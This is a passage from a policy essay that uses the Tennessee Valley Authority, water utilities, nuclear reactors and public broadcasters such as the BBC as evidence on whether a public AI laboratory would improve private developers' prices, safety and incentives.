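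Fudenberg and Koh also point to a use for public research outside the race. In their model, disaster becomes possible once capabilities exceed what safety research can handle. If the danger is low, both firms race, and if it is high enough, they cannot sustain a permanent race. In between, either outcome is possible. Faster progress in safety makes restraint easier to sustain, so a public laboratory that worked only on safety could improve private firms' incentives without narrowing any firm's lead. It could not guarantee restraint, because racing remains a possible outcome at some levels of danger however fast safety research advances.

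## Electricity and water: the Tennessee Valley Authority and other public utilities

Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in May 1933 as a federally owned corporation to control floods, improve navigation and sell electricity from its dams in one of the poorest parts of the country. President Franklin Roosevelt also wanted it to serve as a yardstick for private companies well outside that region.

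The TVA yardstick was a measure of prices, not safety, and TVA's record on prices is a poor guide to its record on safety.

### Prices

The case for the TVA began with a weakness in regulation similar to the one supporters of public AI describe today. Smithsonian Magazine's *Here’s How FDR Explained Making Electricity Public* reports that ten large holding companies owned 75 per cent of the electricity industry by 1930, and that their networks were too big and complicated for the states to regulate. Federal investigators found that the companies overcharged customers, paid little tax and committed financial fraud.

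TVA's first household rates, announced in September 1933, were 3 cents per kilowatt-hour for the first 50 kilowatt-hours each month, 2 cents for the next 150 and less after that. The average American household then used about 50 kilowatt-hours a month and paid about 5.5 cents for each, or about $2.75 in total. The same amount would have cost about $1.50 at TVA's rates.

Private companies responded by cutting prices, suing and eventually selling. Commonwealth and Southern, a holding company with subsidiaries across the South, was the most exposed. HistoryNet describes the contest between Wendell Willkie, the holding company's president, and Roosevelt, who in January 1935 urged the abolition of "the evil of holding companies". The subsidiaries near TVA's territory lowered their household rates soon after TVA announced its own. A group of companies also sued TVA, but the Supreme Court ruled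 in January 1939 that they had no legal right to be free of competition from TVA. That August, Willkie sold the Tennessee Electric Power Company to TVA and local public distributors for $78.6 million.

By 1959, public power had become the only option in much of Tennessee. A law passed that year largely confined TVA to the area it already served, so it stopped competing for neighbouring utilities' customers. People could still compare TVA's prices with those of private companies across the boundary, but they could not switch.

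It is hard to say how much of the fall in private prices was due to TVA. Congress restricted the holding companies in 1935, and generating technology was improving anyway. The average price per unit could also fall without any company cutting its rates, because block tariffs charged a lower rate for each additional block of electricity. Under TVA's first tariff, a household that raised its use from 50 to 200 kilowatt-hours lowered its average price from 3 cents to 2.25 cents per kilowatt-hour.

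The New Deal encouraged cartels in most industries, but in electricity it introduced direct and indirect competition. In *Franklin D. Roosevelt, Electric Utilities, and the Power of Competition*, Emmons (1993) used statistical and econometric evidence to compare this approach with the traditional one of regulating each utility as a natural monopoly, and found that Roosevelt's policy produced better results.

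A second study, Emmons (1997), estimated supply and demand together for 1930 and 1942, using data on utilities in cities of at least 50,000 people. Estimating both matters because lower prices encourage people to use more electricity, and higher use can lower the cost of each unit. A simple comparison might therefore attribute savings from higher sales to public ownership. Public ownership helped to lower prices in this model, which supports the price yardstick, but regulation and competition also helped to lower them.

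*Ownership and the Price of Residential Electricity* (Kitchens and Jaworski, 2016) found a smaller price difference between public and private suppliers than earlier studies had. It used data from more than 15,000 markets, which covered nearly all the electricity generated for American homes. For typical monthly use, the price gap was small in 1935 and negligible by 1940. The earlier studies had found that public suppliers charged less in a sample of large cities, which may not have been typical.

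Public ownership can affect prices even when the gap between public and private prices is negligible. Suppose a private company would charge 6 cents on its own, but a public supplier in the next town charges 4. If the comparison forces the private company down to 4, a researcher will later find no difference between them. Kitchens and Jaworski favour an explanation of this sort. Private companies kept prices down because a town with enough complaints could take over its supply, while elections and the growth of private provision restrained public suppliers. Measuring the effect of a yardstick therefore requires knowing what private firms would have done without it, for safety as well as price.

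### The complaint about subsidised capital

Private companies argued that TVA was an unfair yardstick because its capital cost less. In its early decades, TVA built with federal appropriations and paid no federal income tax, although it made payments to states and counties in place of local taxes. It also charged part of the cost of each dam to flood control and navigation instead of electricity.

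In a hypothetical case, a dam costs $100 million, and TVA assigns $40 million of that to flood control and navigation. If TVA pays 3 per cent a year on the rest, its electricity customers have to cover $1.8 million a year. A private company that builds the same dam for electricity alone and pays 6 per cent has to recover $6 million a year. TVA could then undercut the company even if it produced power no more efficiently. TVA's supporters could reply that flood control was a real benefit and that electricity customers should not have to pay for all of it. Both arguments have some merit, and a fair comparison depends on how accountants divide the cost.

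A subsidised safety record would be open to a similar complaint. If a public AI laboratory used tax revenue to test each model for six months, it would show that such testing was technically possible, but a private developer could object that the laboratory had not shown how to pay for it out of sales. That objection is weaker than it was for electricity, because the cost of testing does not excuse a firm from preventing harm to other people. But it means that a public example alone may not persuade a company to copy it.

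### TVA's safety record

On 22 March 1975 a worker at TVA's Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks around electrical cables and set fire to the foam seal. The fire burned for about seven hours, damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled emergency cooling equipment for one reactor. Operators found another way to cool the reactor, and there was no significant release of radiation.

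The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses American reactors, later imposed stricter fire protection on the whole industry. TVA's accident thus changed private operators' safety practices, but a regulator had to turn the lesson into a rule. An accident at a private plant also led to changes. After the one at Three Mile Island in 1979, reactor operators set up an institute to inspect and rate one another's plants, including TVA's. An industry can evidently organise safety comparisons without a public competitor to start them.

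TVA's nuclear problems grew worse in the following decade. By August 1985 it had shut down all five of its operating reactors because of safety and management problems, and it could not restart them until it had satisfied the NRC. By then, workers at Watts Bar, a plant TVA was still building in Tennessee, had raised thousands of concerns about the quality of the work. The two reactors at the Sequoyah plant restarted in 1988, and the three at Browns Ferry restarted in 1991, 1995 and 2007.

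The worst damage to TVA's neighbours came from coal. On 22 December 2008 a dike collapsed at its Kingston plant in Tennessee and released about 5.4 million cubic yards of wet coal ash, which covered some 300 acres and ran into the Emory River. TVA's inspector general concluded that TVA might have prevented the spill if it had acted on earlier recommendations. The clean-up cost more than $1 billion. TVA has no shareholders to absorb such a loss, so its electricity customers paid most of it. The Environmental Protection Agency issued the first national rule on storing coal ash only after the spill.

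Staff at Watts Bar were again afraid to speak up three decades after the first complaints. In March 2016 the NRC told TVA that it had found a "chilled work environment" among the plant's operators, meaning they did not feel free to raise safety concerns. The finding followed a reactor start-up in November 2015 in which operators had felt pressure from managers to continue despite their doubts. In 2020 the NRC proposed a fine of about $900,000 for violations connected with that start-up, some of which involved giving its inspectors inaccurate information.

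These episodes count against the idea that staff in a public body will speak freely because it has no shareholders. TVA managers still had to meet schedules and budgets. The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026 raised the same worry that staff would stay silent, and the TVA case suggests that public ownership would not have removed it.

But TVA had an outside nuclear regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could keep its reactors shut. Without it, TVA would have decided for itself when Browns Ferry was ready to run again. The nuclear weapons laboratories were in roughly that position for decades, with no outside nuclear regulator.

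The separation between TVA and the NRC is limited because both belong to the same government. In 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed several TVA directors, leaving the board with too few members to make major decisions, and also dismissed an NRC commissioner. After new directors took office, the board decided in February 2026 to keep burning coal at Kingston, which TVA had planned to stop. A president who wanted TVA to move faster could put pressure on both the operator and its regulator, whereas a private utility faces this form of political capture only through its regulator.

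### How governments regulate other governments

One utility's accidents cannot show whether public operators are generally less safe. Konisky and Teodoro (2015) studied this question in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, using data on thousands of public and private facilities subject to the same American environmental laws.

They start with the incentives that managers face. A private utility can usually pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, through the market or a formal rate case. A public manager who needs the same equipment has to persuade politicians to accept higher bills or spend tax money, which makes compliance harder. Public managers also have less reason to fear penalties, because a fine on a public agency falls on the public that the regulator is meant to protect, and the regulator can't realistically close an agency that provides an essential service.

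Public agencies also have allies who can change the law for them. TVA fought environmental law over the Tellico Dam, lost in court, and then won an exemption from Congress. Earlier case studies found that TVA also resisted the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act. Konisky and Teodoro therefore predicted that public bodies would break more rules than private firms and that regulators would punish them less.

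The air pollution analysis covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals between 2000 and 2011. Governments owned about 11 per cent of the plants and 18 per cent of the hospitals. Public and private owners run similar equipment, which makes the comparison fairer than one between a city incinerator and a private smelter. The analysis controlled for a facility's size, its past violations and inspections, local income and demographics, and differences between states and years.

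In an average year, just over 11 per cent of these facilities were violating an air pollution rule, and just over 5 per cent were classed as high-priority violators, a more serious status. Public ownership raised the probability of each by about one percentage point, which was 9 per cent above the average for violations in general and 20 per cent above the average for high-priority status. When the sample included every type of facility that reports to the federal government, public facilities still did slightly worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

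The results on punishment are less consistent. Public power plants and hospitals that broke the rules were about 20 per cent less likely than private ones to be fined. They were only about 1 per cent less likely to receive some kind of sanction, which was not statistically significant. Public water utilities were 3 per cent less likely to face formal enforcement, also not a significant difference (p = 0.18). Konisky and Teodoro treat the water result as support for their argument because their data cover nearly every relevant utility. I would put more weight on the fines, because that difference is larger and statistically significant.

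Two coal ash spills fit the pattern. Tennessee fined TVA $11.5 million for Kingston. Duke Energy, a private company, agreed to pay $102 million and pleaded guilty to federal crimes after a much smaller spill in North Carolina in 2014. Prosecutors in the Duke case had evidence about several sites and relied on different laws, so the penalties are not strictly comparable.

These findings are hard to reconcile with the theory of Hart and colleagues, in which a public manager gains less than a private owner from lowering quality to save money. Their model leaves out voters who object to higher bills. A public AI laboratory would probably not sell voters an essential service, but it would depend on an annual budget. Its manager might find it easier to ask for money for a more capable model than for another round of tests.

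Part of the difference may also arise because governments sometimes run hospitals and water systems that private firms do not want, in places where compliance is harder. The controls for poverty and unemployment partly account for this, but Konisky and Teodoro compared existing facilities and did not follow the same ones through a change of owner.

The NRC's treatment of TVA suggests a partial solution. The NRC could refuse to let a reactor run until TVA had fixed it, without having to fine TVA into compliance or threaten to abolish it. That power works on public operators as well as private ones. A regulator with similar power over the release of AI models would depend less on fines, but it would still need the political independence to use that power against its own government.

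### Drinking water

Water systems provide the largest set of comparisons, because the United States has tens of thousands of them and all must meet Safe Drinking Water Act standards. A system commits a health violation when it exceeds the limit for a contaminant or fails to treat the water as required, and a monitoring violation when it fails to test the water or report the results properly. The distinction matters for AI too, because a developer can fail by releasing a dangerous model or by not testing whether a model is dangerous.

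*The effects of ownership and benchmark competition* (Wallsten and Kosec, 2008) covers every community water system in the country and finds little overall difference between public and private ones. *National trends in drinking water quality violations* (Allaire, Wu and Lall, 2018) covers a much longer period and finds that private systems did slightly better on health. *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership* (Fu, Liu and Swallow, 2020) finds that public and private owners each did worse on one kind of violation. Sorensen Montoya (2024) follows municipal systems that private companies bought.

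| Study | Systems and period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wallsten and Kosec | All community systems, 1997–2003 | Little difference overall; the direction varies with size and type of violation |
| Konisky and Teodoro | 4,277 systems serving at least 10,000 people, 2010–2013 | Public systems had 14% more health violations and 29% more monitoring violations, relative to the averages |
| Allaire and colleagues | 17,900 systems serving more than 500 people, 1982–2015 | Private systems were 1.0 percentage point less likely to have a health violation in a given year, against an average of 8.0% |
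| Fu and colleagues | Public and private systems in the federal violations database | Public systems had more health violations but fewer monitoring violations |
| Sorensen Montoya | Municipal systems sold to private companies | 1.4 fewer violations after the sale, and a 20% fall in an index of contaminants |

The studies disagree most about large systems. Wallsten and Kosec found that among systems serving more than 100,000 people, private ones had more contaminant violations and fewer monitoring violations than public ones. Among small systems, the reverse was true. Allaire and colleagues found that large private systems were especially unlikely to break health standards. The two papers covered different years and used different methods, which could affect the results because some of these differences are small.

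Poor data add to the uncertainty. Allaire and colleagues report that the national database omits or misrecords an estimated 26 to 38 per cent of health violations. It includes only 9 to 23 per cent of monitoring violations, so they left these out of their study. The missing data weaken the evidence for the largest effect in Konisky and Teodoro's water results, the 29 per cent difference in monitoring violations. Konisky and Teodoro argue that states are more likely to overlook violations by public systems, which would make the true difference larger, but the direction of the error is difficult to check.

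Even the ownership data are unreliable. The GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the EPA gives states no definitions of the ownership types and does not verify or correct what they enter. Random mistakes in recording ownership tend to make public and private systems look more alike than they are.

Sorensen Montoya's study avoids several of these problems. It compares changes in systems that were sold with changes in similar systems that were not, a method called difference-in-differences, and it measures contaminants as well as recorded violations. An index of contaminants that pose an immediate threat to health fell by 30 per cent. This is the best evidence here that private ownership can improve safety. But a city is most likely to sell when its system needs investment the city cannot afford, and a buyer with money might improve such a system more than an average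 one. The result may therefore not apply to systems that cities did not want to sell.

Public water systems can also get money without being sold. *Water Works*, a study of 266 million readings from 48 states, found that the share of readings above current health standards fell by half between 2003 and 2019. Federal loans to water systems under the Safe Drinking Water Act reduced pollution. A government can therefore pay for safety directly, whoever owns the operator, and it can do the same for AI.

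### Child health after privatisation

Studies outside the United States have measured health directly. In the 1990s Argentina privatised water companies that served about 30 per cent of its municipalities. Galiani, Gertler and Schargrodsky (2005), in *Water for Life*, compared child deaths there, before and after the change, with those in municipalities that kept their existing suppliers. Child mortality fell by 8 per cent where water was privatised, and by 26 per cent in the poorest of those areas. The fall came from fewer deaths from infectious and parasitic diseases. Deaths from causes unrelated to water did not change, which makes it less likely that better hospitals or rising incomes explain the result.

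Kosec's *The child health implications of privatizing Africa's urban water supply* uses data on children in 39 African countries from 1986 to 2010. After private companies became involved in a city's piped water supply, the share of children under five with diarrhoea fell by 5.6 percentage points, or 35 per cent of the average. More households also came to rely on piped water.

Better access probably explains much of the benefit in both studies. A family that stops drinking from a polluted well becomes healthier even if the new supplier is no more careful than the old one. The results show that private investment can save lives where a public service does not reach everyone, but they provide little evidence about whether a private firm takes more precautions with a product it already sells.

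Sanitation and water quality also improved when Uruguay nationalised all its private water companies. Child deaths from water-related causes appeared to fall, though the change was not statistically significant in most versions of the analysis. Because the nationalisation covered every private company, neither the government nor the firms could pick the easiest cases, as they can when a city chooses which system to sell. Since services have improved after both privatisation and nationalisation, the quality of the previous owner may matter more than whether the new one is public or private.

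### Reactors in a competitive market

Around 2000, price-regulated utilities in the United States sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent companies that had to earn their income in competitive electricity markets. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared changes in safety at the sold reactors with those at reactors that stayed under price regulation, and found that safety improved after the sales.

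The measures included fires, serious enforcement actions, workers' exposure to radiation and "initiating events", which are unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction. Hausman notes in a summary of the paper that the estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. The reactors also produced more electricity after the sales, which one might have expected to cause more accidents.

Hausman's explanation is that unsafe events became more expensive for the owner. Suppose a reactor earns $1 million a day above its running costs. If an accident shuts it for a month, an owner in a competitive market loses $30 million on top of the repairs. A utility whose regulator sets prices to cover its costs may lose much less, because customers pay part of the bill. The sale therefore gave managers a stronger reason to maintain the plant.

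The improvement may have been smaller than it first appeared. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods of this research, and found much smaller and less significant effects on initiating events. The effect was not statistically significant when they used only data from before 2008, or left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. Read cautiously, the evidence suggests that the sales did not make initiating events more common, and may have made them somewhat rarer.

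The study also provides only limited evidence about public ownership. Most of the utilities that sold reactors had private shareholders, and TVA kept its reactors, so the study mainly compares private companies under two systems of payment. Hausman also points out that the result depends on a strict regulator that can shut an unsafe plant, and that nobody can directly measure the most important risk, a catastrophic accident.

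For AI developers, the important condition is that an accident stops their income. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 interrupted training, but customers could still use the models it had already released. A rule that took a model off the market after a serious incident would bring a developer's incentives closer to those of the reactor owners without requiring the government to own a model.

### Effects on neighbouring suppliers

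Most of these studies compare public operators with private ones without measuring how either affects the other. Wallsten and Kosec come closest, by testing yardstick competition, which they call benchmark competition. Households can rarely choose their water supplier, but they can complain to their representatives if nearby systems do better. Wallsten and Kosec measured this competition by how widely a county's water connections were spread among systems. Residents can spot a bad system more easily when ten share the county than when one supplies everyone and there is no local comparison.

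Counties with more benchmark competition had fewer contaminant and monitoring violations, and this relationship was more consistent than any effect of ownership. An earlier version, *Public or Private Drinking Water* (Kosec and Wallsten, 2005), also found that households spent less on water where benchmark competition was combined with private ownership, so here the evidence on price agrees with the evidence on safety.

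Such comparisons are possible because the law sets common standards for water systems and requires each one to send customers an annual report listing its violations, their likely causes and their effects on health. AI developers have no equivalent duty to report comparable test results to customers.

The study does not show that the neighbouring system has to be public, because its measure counts systems regardless of who owns them. Public systems serve about 80 per cent of Americans, so many of the comparisons were between public systems. Counties with many systems may also differ from others in ways the analysis did not capture. None of these studies tracked violations at private systems before and after a public one opened nearby, which would be a direct test.

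The threat of a public takeover may affect private suppliers more than the presence of a public supplier nearby. Kitchens and Jaworski thought this threat restrained electricity prices in the 1930s, and Allaire and colleagues suggest that it may help explain why private water companies break fewer health rules. A large company has a lot to lose if it delivers bad water and a city takes over its pipes. The threat's effect on safety remains a conjecture, because neither the violations data nor the price data measure what managers feared. A government would also find it harder to make the threat credible to a frontier AI company. Many of the company's researchers might leave if the government took it over, whereas a city that takes over a waterworks gets pipes and pumps that it knows how to run.

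The threat of a takeover can even reduce spending on safety. Wallsten and Kosec cite research by Troesken and Geddes on the early twentieth century, when many American cities bought out their private water companies. The companies had invested too little in their networks, but Troesken and Geddes argue that they held back because they expected the cities to seize the assets without paying full value. An AI company that expected nationalisation might likewise put off safety work that would take years to pay for itself.

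## Public broadcasters and their commercial rivals

Broadcasting is a closer parallel to a public option in AI than electricity or water, because viewers can switch between public and commercial channels in a second. Supporters of public broadcasting also make a bolder claim than the founders of the TVA did. They say a good public broadcaster improves its rivals' programmes as well as its own, because commercial channels have to match its quality to keep their viewers.

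Broadcasting also has a long record of political capture, since politicians usually care more about who runs the news than about who runs water utilities.

### How the BBC is funded and governed

The BBC, Britain's public broadcaster, operates under a royal charter that the government renews about every ten years. The current charter expires at the end of 2027. Households must pay an annual licence fee if they watch live television on any channel or use the BBC's streaming service. The fee was £180 in December 2026 (Hibbs, 2026, *PM says BBC licence fee must be 'fair to everyone'*). Because this money is earmarked, the BBC does not compete with schools and hospitals in each year's budget, but ministers set the fee.

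A board of fourteen runs the BBC and appoints its chief executive, the director general. Ministers choose the chair and four other members. Ofcom, which regulates commercial television, has also regulated the BBC since 2017. Before then, the BBC's own governing bodies enforced many of its standards, including impartiality.

The state also regulates the BBC's main competitors. ITV, Channel 4 and Channel 5 earn their money from advertising but have legal duties to provide news and other public service programmes, and the state owns Channel 4. If these channels make good programmes, the reason may be their duties as much as their rivalry with the BBC.

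### Whether a public rival raises quality

In 1999, the consultancy McKinsey made an influential case for the BBC's effect on its rivals, in a comparison of public broadcasters around the world that the BBC had commissioned. It described a virtuous circle in which a public broadcaster makes distinctive and popular programmes, commercial channels respond with better programmes of their own, and viewers come to expect more from everyone. The circle depends on a large audience, because a commercial channel has no reason to copy a broadcaster that few people watch. A public AI model that lagged far behind commercial models in capability would face the same difficulty.

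The measurements behind this argument were weak. McKinsey judged distinctiveness by the amount of factual, cultural and children's programming, according to a critique on openDemocracy. The consultants also suggested that public broadcasters were more rigorous and less sensationalist than commercial ones, but based this on anecdotal evidence they did not present. McKinsey's *Review of Public Service Broadcasting around the world* (2004), written for Ofcom, covered twelve countries through interviews, desk research and counts of programming. These counts measure how much of each kind of programme a channel broadcasts, but not the programmes' quality.

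The BBC published another study in 2013, claiming that public broadcasting starts a "race to the top". Among the 14 territories it covered, those with more public funding per head also had higher commercial revenues, according to Advanced Television's *BBC ‘boosts commercial TV’* (2013). The BBC has an interest in this claim, and the correlation doesn't establish it. Rich countries can afford higher licence fees and also attract more advertising, so public funding and commercial revenues would rise together even if public broadcasters had no effect on commercial ones.

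*What If There Were No BBC Television?* (Barwise and Picard, 2014) estimated what the British market of 2012 would have looked like without BBC television. The BBC spent £1.6 billion on programmes that year, and the other broadcasters spent £4.3 billion. The paper assumed that without BBC television, the others would attract more subscribers and advertising, and would spend the same share of their income on programmes as before. In the central scenario, revenue rose by 7 per cent at the commercial channels with public service duties and by 22 per cent at the rest, which were mostly pay television.

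In Barwise and Picard's central scenario, the other broadcasters spent about 15 per cent more on programmes, but they would have had to spend about 37 per cent more to replace what the BBC spent. Total spending on programmes therefore fell by about £0.95 billion. Spending on new British programmes fell by 40 per cent, because pay television put most of its money into sport and films. Across the range of scenarios that Barwise and Picard thought plausible, total spending fell by 5 to 25 per cent and spending on new British programmes by 25 to 50 per cent.

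The study did not test the virtuous circle, though people often cite these figures in support of it. Barwise and Picard deliberately gave the BBC's critics the benefit of the doubt by assuming that the BBC crowds out commercial spending. They mention only as an alternative hypothesis that the BBC makes rivals "compete on quality", which would make the loss larger. The study shows that commercial channels would probably not have replaced the BBC's spending, but it provides no evidence that ITV made better programmes because the BBC existed.

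Children's television is a more direct test, and the result is discouraging. British law used to require ITV and other commercial channels with public service duties to show a minimum amount of it. Parliament removed those quotas in 2003, a year after the BBC launched two children's channels. According to Ofcom, the commercial channels' spending on children's programmes fell from £59 million in 2003 to £3 million in 2013. A ban on advertising junk food to children also reduced their income, and the BBC's new channels may have taken some of their audience. But a strong public rival did not keep them making these programmes once the legal duty had gone. Safety testing is similar to children's television in that it costs money and brings in little revenue.

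### What viewers know and what they can judge

Curran, Iyengar and two colleagues (2009), in *Media System, Public Knowledge and Democracy*, compared what people learn from the news in Denmark and Finland, where public service television is strong, the United States, where commercial television dominates, and Britain, which has a mixture. They analysed about 5,750 television items and 19,600 newspaper items from four weeks in early 2007, then surveyed about 1,000 adults in each country on 28 topics in the news. Danes and Finns answered 62 to 67 per cent of the questions on serious news correctly, compared with 59 per cent for the British and 40 per cent for Americans.

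Public service television also gave more attention to public affairs and foreign news than American commercial television. In a follow-up paper, *Cross-National versus Individual-Level Differences in Political Information* (2010), Iyengar, Curran and colleagues found that the knowledge gap between people who were interested in politics and people who were not was widest in the United States and smallest in Scandinavia. They attribute this to people coming across serious news without looking for it when popular channels show a lot of it.

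These are correlations across only four countries, which also differ in schooling, inequality and size. According to the 2009 paper itself, wider social conditions matter more than the organisation of the media. Neither study followed commercial channels before and after a public one arrived, so the results show at most that people know more where public television is strong.

Even good evidence of a virtuous circle in television would be hard to apply to AI safety. Viewers can judge a drama within an hour and change channels, so a commercial broadcaster soon finds out that it has fallen behind. Most people who use an AI model cannot check its safety in this way, so a developer that falls behind on safety may not lose any users.

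Some faults in broadcasting are also hard for audiences to detect, and the BBC's record on these is less reassuring. In October 2024 its current affairs programme *Panorama* joined two passages that Donald Trump had delivered nearly an hour apart in a speech on the day of the 2021 Capitol riot, which made his words sound more like a direct call for violence. Few viewers could have noticed the edit. A former adviser on editorial standards criticised it in an internal memo, but public ownership did not make the BBC open about the fault, and the public learned of it only when the memo leaked a year after the broadcast.

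### Crowding out

Commercial broadcasters have long complained that a subsidised rival takes their audience. Whether this is true depends on what they would have broadcast without that rival, as American radio illustrates.

Suppose a classical music station costs $1 million a year to run and earns $20 a year in advertising for each regular listener. In a large city with 80,000 regular listeners, it would earn $1.6 million, enough to support a commercial station. If a public station opens and takes half the audience, the commercial station earns only $800,000 and closes or switches to pop music. The city still has one classical station, and the subsidy has mostly changed who runs it. In a town with 10,000 classical listeners, a commercial station would earn only $200,000 and would never have opened, so a public station there gives people something they would not otherwise have.

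*Public Radio in the United States* (Berry and Waldfogel, 1997; journal version 1999) found that public classical music stations tended to crowd out commercial ones in larger markets. The effect was much smaller for jazz, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Does Public Radio Compete with Commercial Radio?* (1998). Most of the government's money went to stations with no commercial competitor in the same format, but about a quarter supported direct competition with commercial stations.

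The dispute over the BBC concerns the same comparison. In a report for Ofcom, the economist Helen Weeds separates what viewers want as consumers from what society wants for its citizens, such as an informed electorate. Digital television and streaming have made it much easier for companies to sell consumers what they want. The argument that the market would fail to supply popular drama is therefore weaker than when there were only a few channels, but the same may not be true of the argument about local news or children's programmes.

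Studies in Europe have found little evidence that public broadcasters crowd out commercial rivals. *Crowding Out* (Sehl, Fletcher and Picard, 2020) compared commercial television and online news across the 28 countries then in the European Union and found little or no support for the idea that public media damage the market. The Reuters Institute's *Does public service media crowd out private news publishers?* describes a newer Swiss study with a similar result. It also cites a 2017 survey in six countries, which found no significant negative relationship between using public news and paying, or being willing to pay, for online news.

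Academics wrote these studies, which makes them more credible than research commissioned by broadcasters or publishers. But Picard also co-wrote the study of Britain without the BBC, so the literature is less varied than a list of titles suggests. A modest effect is also hard to detect by comparing countries, because wealth and language influence commercial revenue. In the surveys, people with a strong interest in news may both use public services and pay for newspapers, which would hide any tendency of free public news to make a given person less willing to pay.

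The public broadcasters' own association, the EBU (2026), claims that public media benefit private ones. In Finland, a 1 per cent increase in the share of page views going to the public broadcaster's news was associated with a 0.19 per cent increase in traditional publishers' page views. A week with a big story could produce both increases, since people would read more news everywhere.

British commercial broadcasters have an additional protection against crowding out that AI developers lack. The BBC sells no advertising to British viewers, so advertisers compete for time on the other channels and pay more for it. Barwise and Picard estimate that without the BBC, viewers might see up to 50 per cent more advertisements, but advertisers would pay less for each viewing, so total advertising revenue might fall by up to 15 per cent or rise by up to 25 per cent. A public AI model would compete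 for customers who pay developers directly, so a developer could lose revenue with nothing to offset the loss.

### Political capture

*Who Owns the Media?* (Djankov, McLiesh and colleagues, 2003) found that governments owned about 29 per cent of the largest newspapers and 60 per cent of the largest television stations across 97 countries. It compared two theories of why governments own media. In the public interest theory, they do so to correct market failures, so citizens should be better informed and better served where state ownership is higher. In public choice theory, politicians own media to stay in power, so higher state ownership should go with less freedom and worse government.

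The evidence mostly supported public choice theory. Countries with more state ownership of the media had less press freedom, fewer political rights and worse results in education and health. An earlier World Bank version of *Who Owns the Media?* adds that the harm did not seem limited to countries with a state monopoly, so private rivals were not enough to prevent it. The link with political and economic freedom was weaker for television than for newspapers, perhaps because many democracies have a public broadcaster but few have state newspapers.

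Again, this is a correlation. A government that imprisons its critics may also want to own newspapers, so state ownership may be a result of repression rather than its cause. Hungary and Poland are more informative because researchers can compare the same broadcasters before and after a change of government.

In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won a two-thirds majority in 2010 and passed new media laws within months. Parliament appointed only Fidesz nominees, for nine-year terms, to a new Media Council that oversaw public and private broadcasting. The government moved the public broadcasters' staff and property into a single fund, which dismissed about 1,000 employees in 2011. Political control later spread to private media, and in 2018 friendly owners gave more than 470 outlets to one pro-government foundation.

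Poland had more formal protection, because its constitution entrusts the public interest in broadcasting to a National Broadcasting Council. After winning the 2015 election, the Law and Justice party let a minister appoint the heads of public television and radio, then gave that power to a new council in which it had a majority. Poland's constitutional court ruled in December 2016 that bypassing the older council was unconstitutional, but the government kept its new arrangement. Election observers found in 2023 that public television openly promoted the ruling party.

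The next government acted without first restoring the old procedure. In December 2023 its culture minister used company law to dismiss the broadcasters' managers, and technicians took the public news channel off the air. The president vetoed the broadcasters' funding, and the minister then put the companies into liquidation. Supporters said there was no other way to end the capture, but some human rights lawyers who had criticised Law and Justice doubted that the method was legal. Once a party has captured a public body, its opponents may have to break with procedure to undo the capture, which sets a precedent.

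Private rivals in both countries protected viewers by offering an alternative to public broadcasters whose standards had fallen, though this is not how the virtuous circle predicts rivals will behave. The Hungarian channel RTL Klub reported on the government more critically after a new advertising tax hit it hard in 2014. In Poland, viewers who distrusted public television could watch the American-owned TVN. These cases count in favour of a public option over full nationalisation, which would leave users of a captured AI model with no alternative.

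### The end of federal funding in the United States

American public broadcasting consists of hundreds of local stations, most of which buy programmes from two national organisations, NPR for radio and PBS for television. Congress created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting in 1967 to pass federal money to the stations without letting politicians choose the programmes. Congress also approved the money two years in advance, so that a hostile Congress could not cut it immediately.

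That safeguard failed in 2025, when Congress voted to take back $1.1 billion it had already allocated (Nieman Reports, *How Will Public Media in the U.S. Survive?*). The corporation closed. Over the following year, stations and networks laid off more than 500 people, according to a count cited in NPR's report on its own sector, *Rage-giving, innovation and cuts* (Folkenflik, 2026). PBS dismissed 15 per cent of its workforce.

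President Trump had first tried to stop the funding by executive order. NPR and several stations sued, and in March 2026 they won because the order violated the Constitution. But the courts could not make Congress fund them.

Donors gave more than most managers had expected. WNIN, a station in Evansville, Indiana, lost $1.5 million in state and federal money, about half its budget, and laid off 20 per cent of its staff. Its members then gave just over $1 million, about 40 per cent more than usual, and the station expected to end the year with a surplus. NPR still had 242 member stations, only two fewer than a year earlier. It is too early to know whether this will last, and the head of a Los Angeles station told Folkenflik that donations were already falling back.

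South Dakota's public broadcaster shows how a funder can change programmes without censoring anyone. To keep its state funding, it had promised full coverage of the legislature and school sports. When its federal funding ended, it kept those commitments and dismissed seven of its eleven journalists, though it later rehired one with donations. A public AI laboratory with a shrinking budget might similarly protect the projects its legislators cared about and cut safety tests.

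These cuts could eventually be a good test of crowding out, because researchers can see whether commercial stations fill the gaps. But few gaps have appeared, because donations have kept most public stations open.

### The BBC since the *Panorama* edit

The leaked memo about the *Panorama* programme led to the resignations of the BBC's director general, Tim Davie, and its head of news, Deborah Turness, in November 2025. The BBC apologised for the edit but rejected Trump's claim for compensation, and he sued it for $10 billion the following month.

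People disagreed about what the affair showed about the BBC's independence. Some critics saw it as proof of a left-wing bias that management had refused to admit. Others blamed pressure from the right, particularly from Robbie Gibb, a former head of communications for a Conservative prime minister, whom a Conservative government had appointed to the board. Gibb denied any plot. If either side is right, the board did not do its job well, but the government neither removed Davie nor chose his successor, the former Google executive Matt Brittin.

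Money is a more lasting source of political influence. In 2010 ministers froze the licence fee until 2017 and made the BBC use the same income to pay for the World Service, a Welsh-language channel and other things. Barwise and Picard describe this as an effective 20 per cent cut. The BBC's share of British television revenue fell from 47.8 per cent in 1985 to 22.1 per cent in 2012, mainly because pay television and advertising grew faster than the fee.

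The BBC's position in late 2026 is uncertain. Fewer households are paying the licence fee, and *BBC Royal Charter Review* (2026), a House of Commons committee report, warned in October that the BBC faced "managed decline" unless something changed. Two weeks earlier, *Time for a “bold, confident and unapologetic” approach* (2026), a House of Lords committee report, had argued that ministers should not give the BBC new duties without the money to carry them out.

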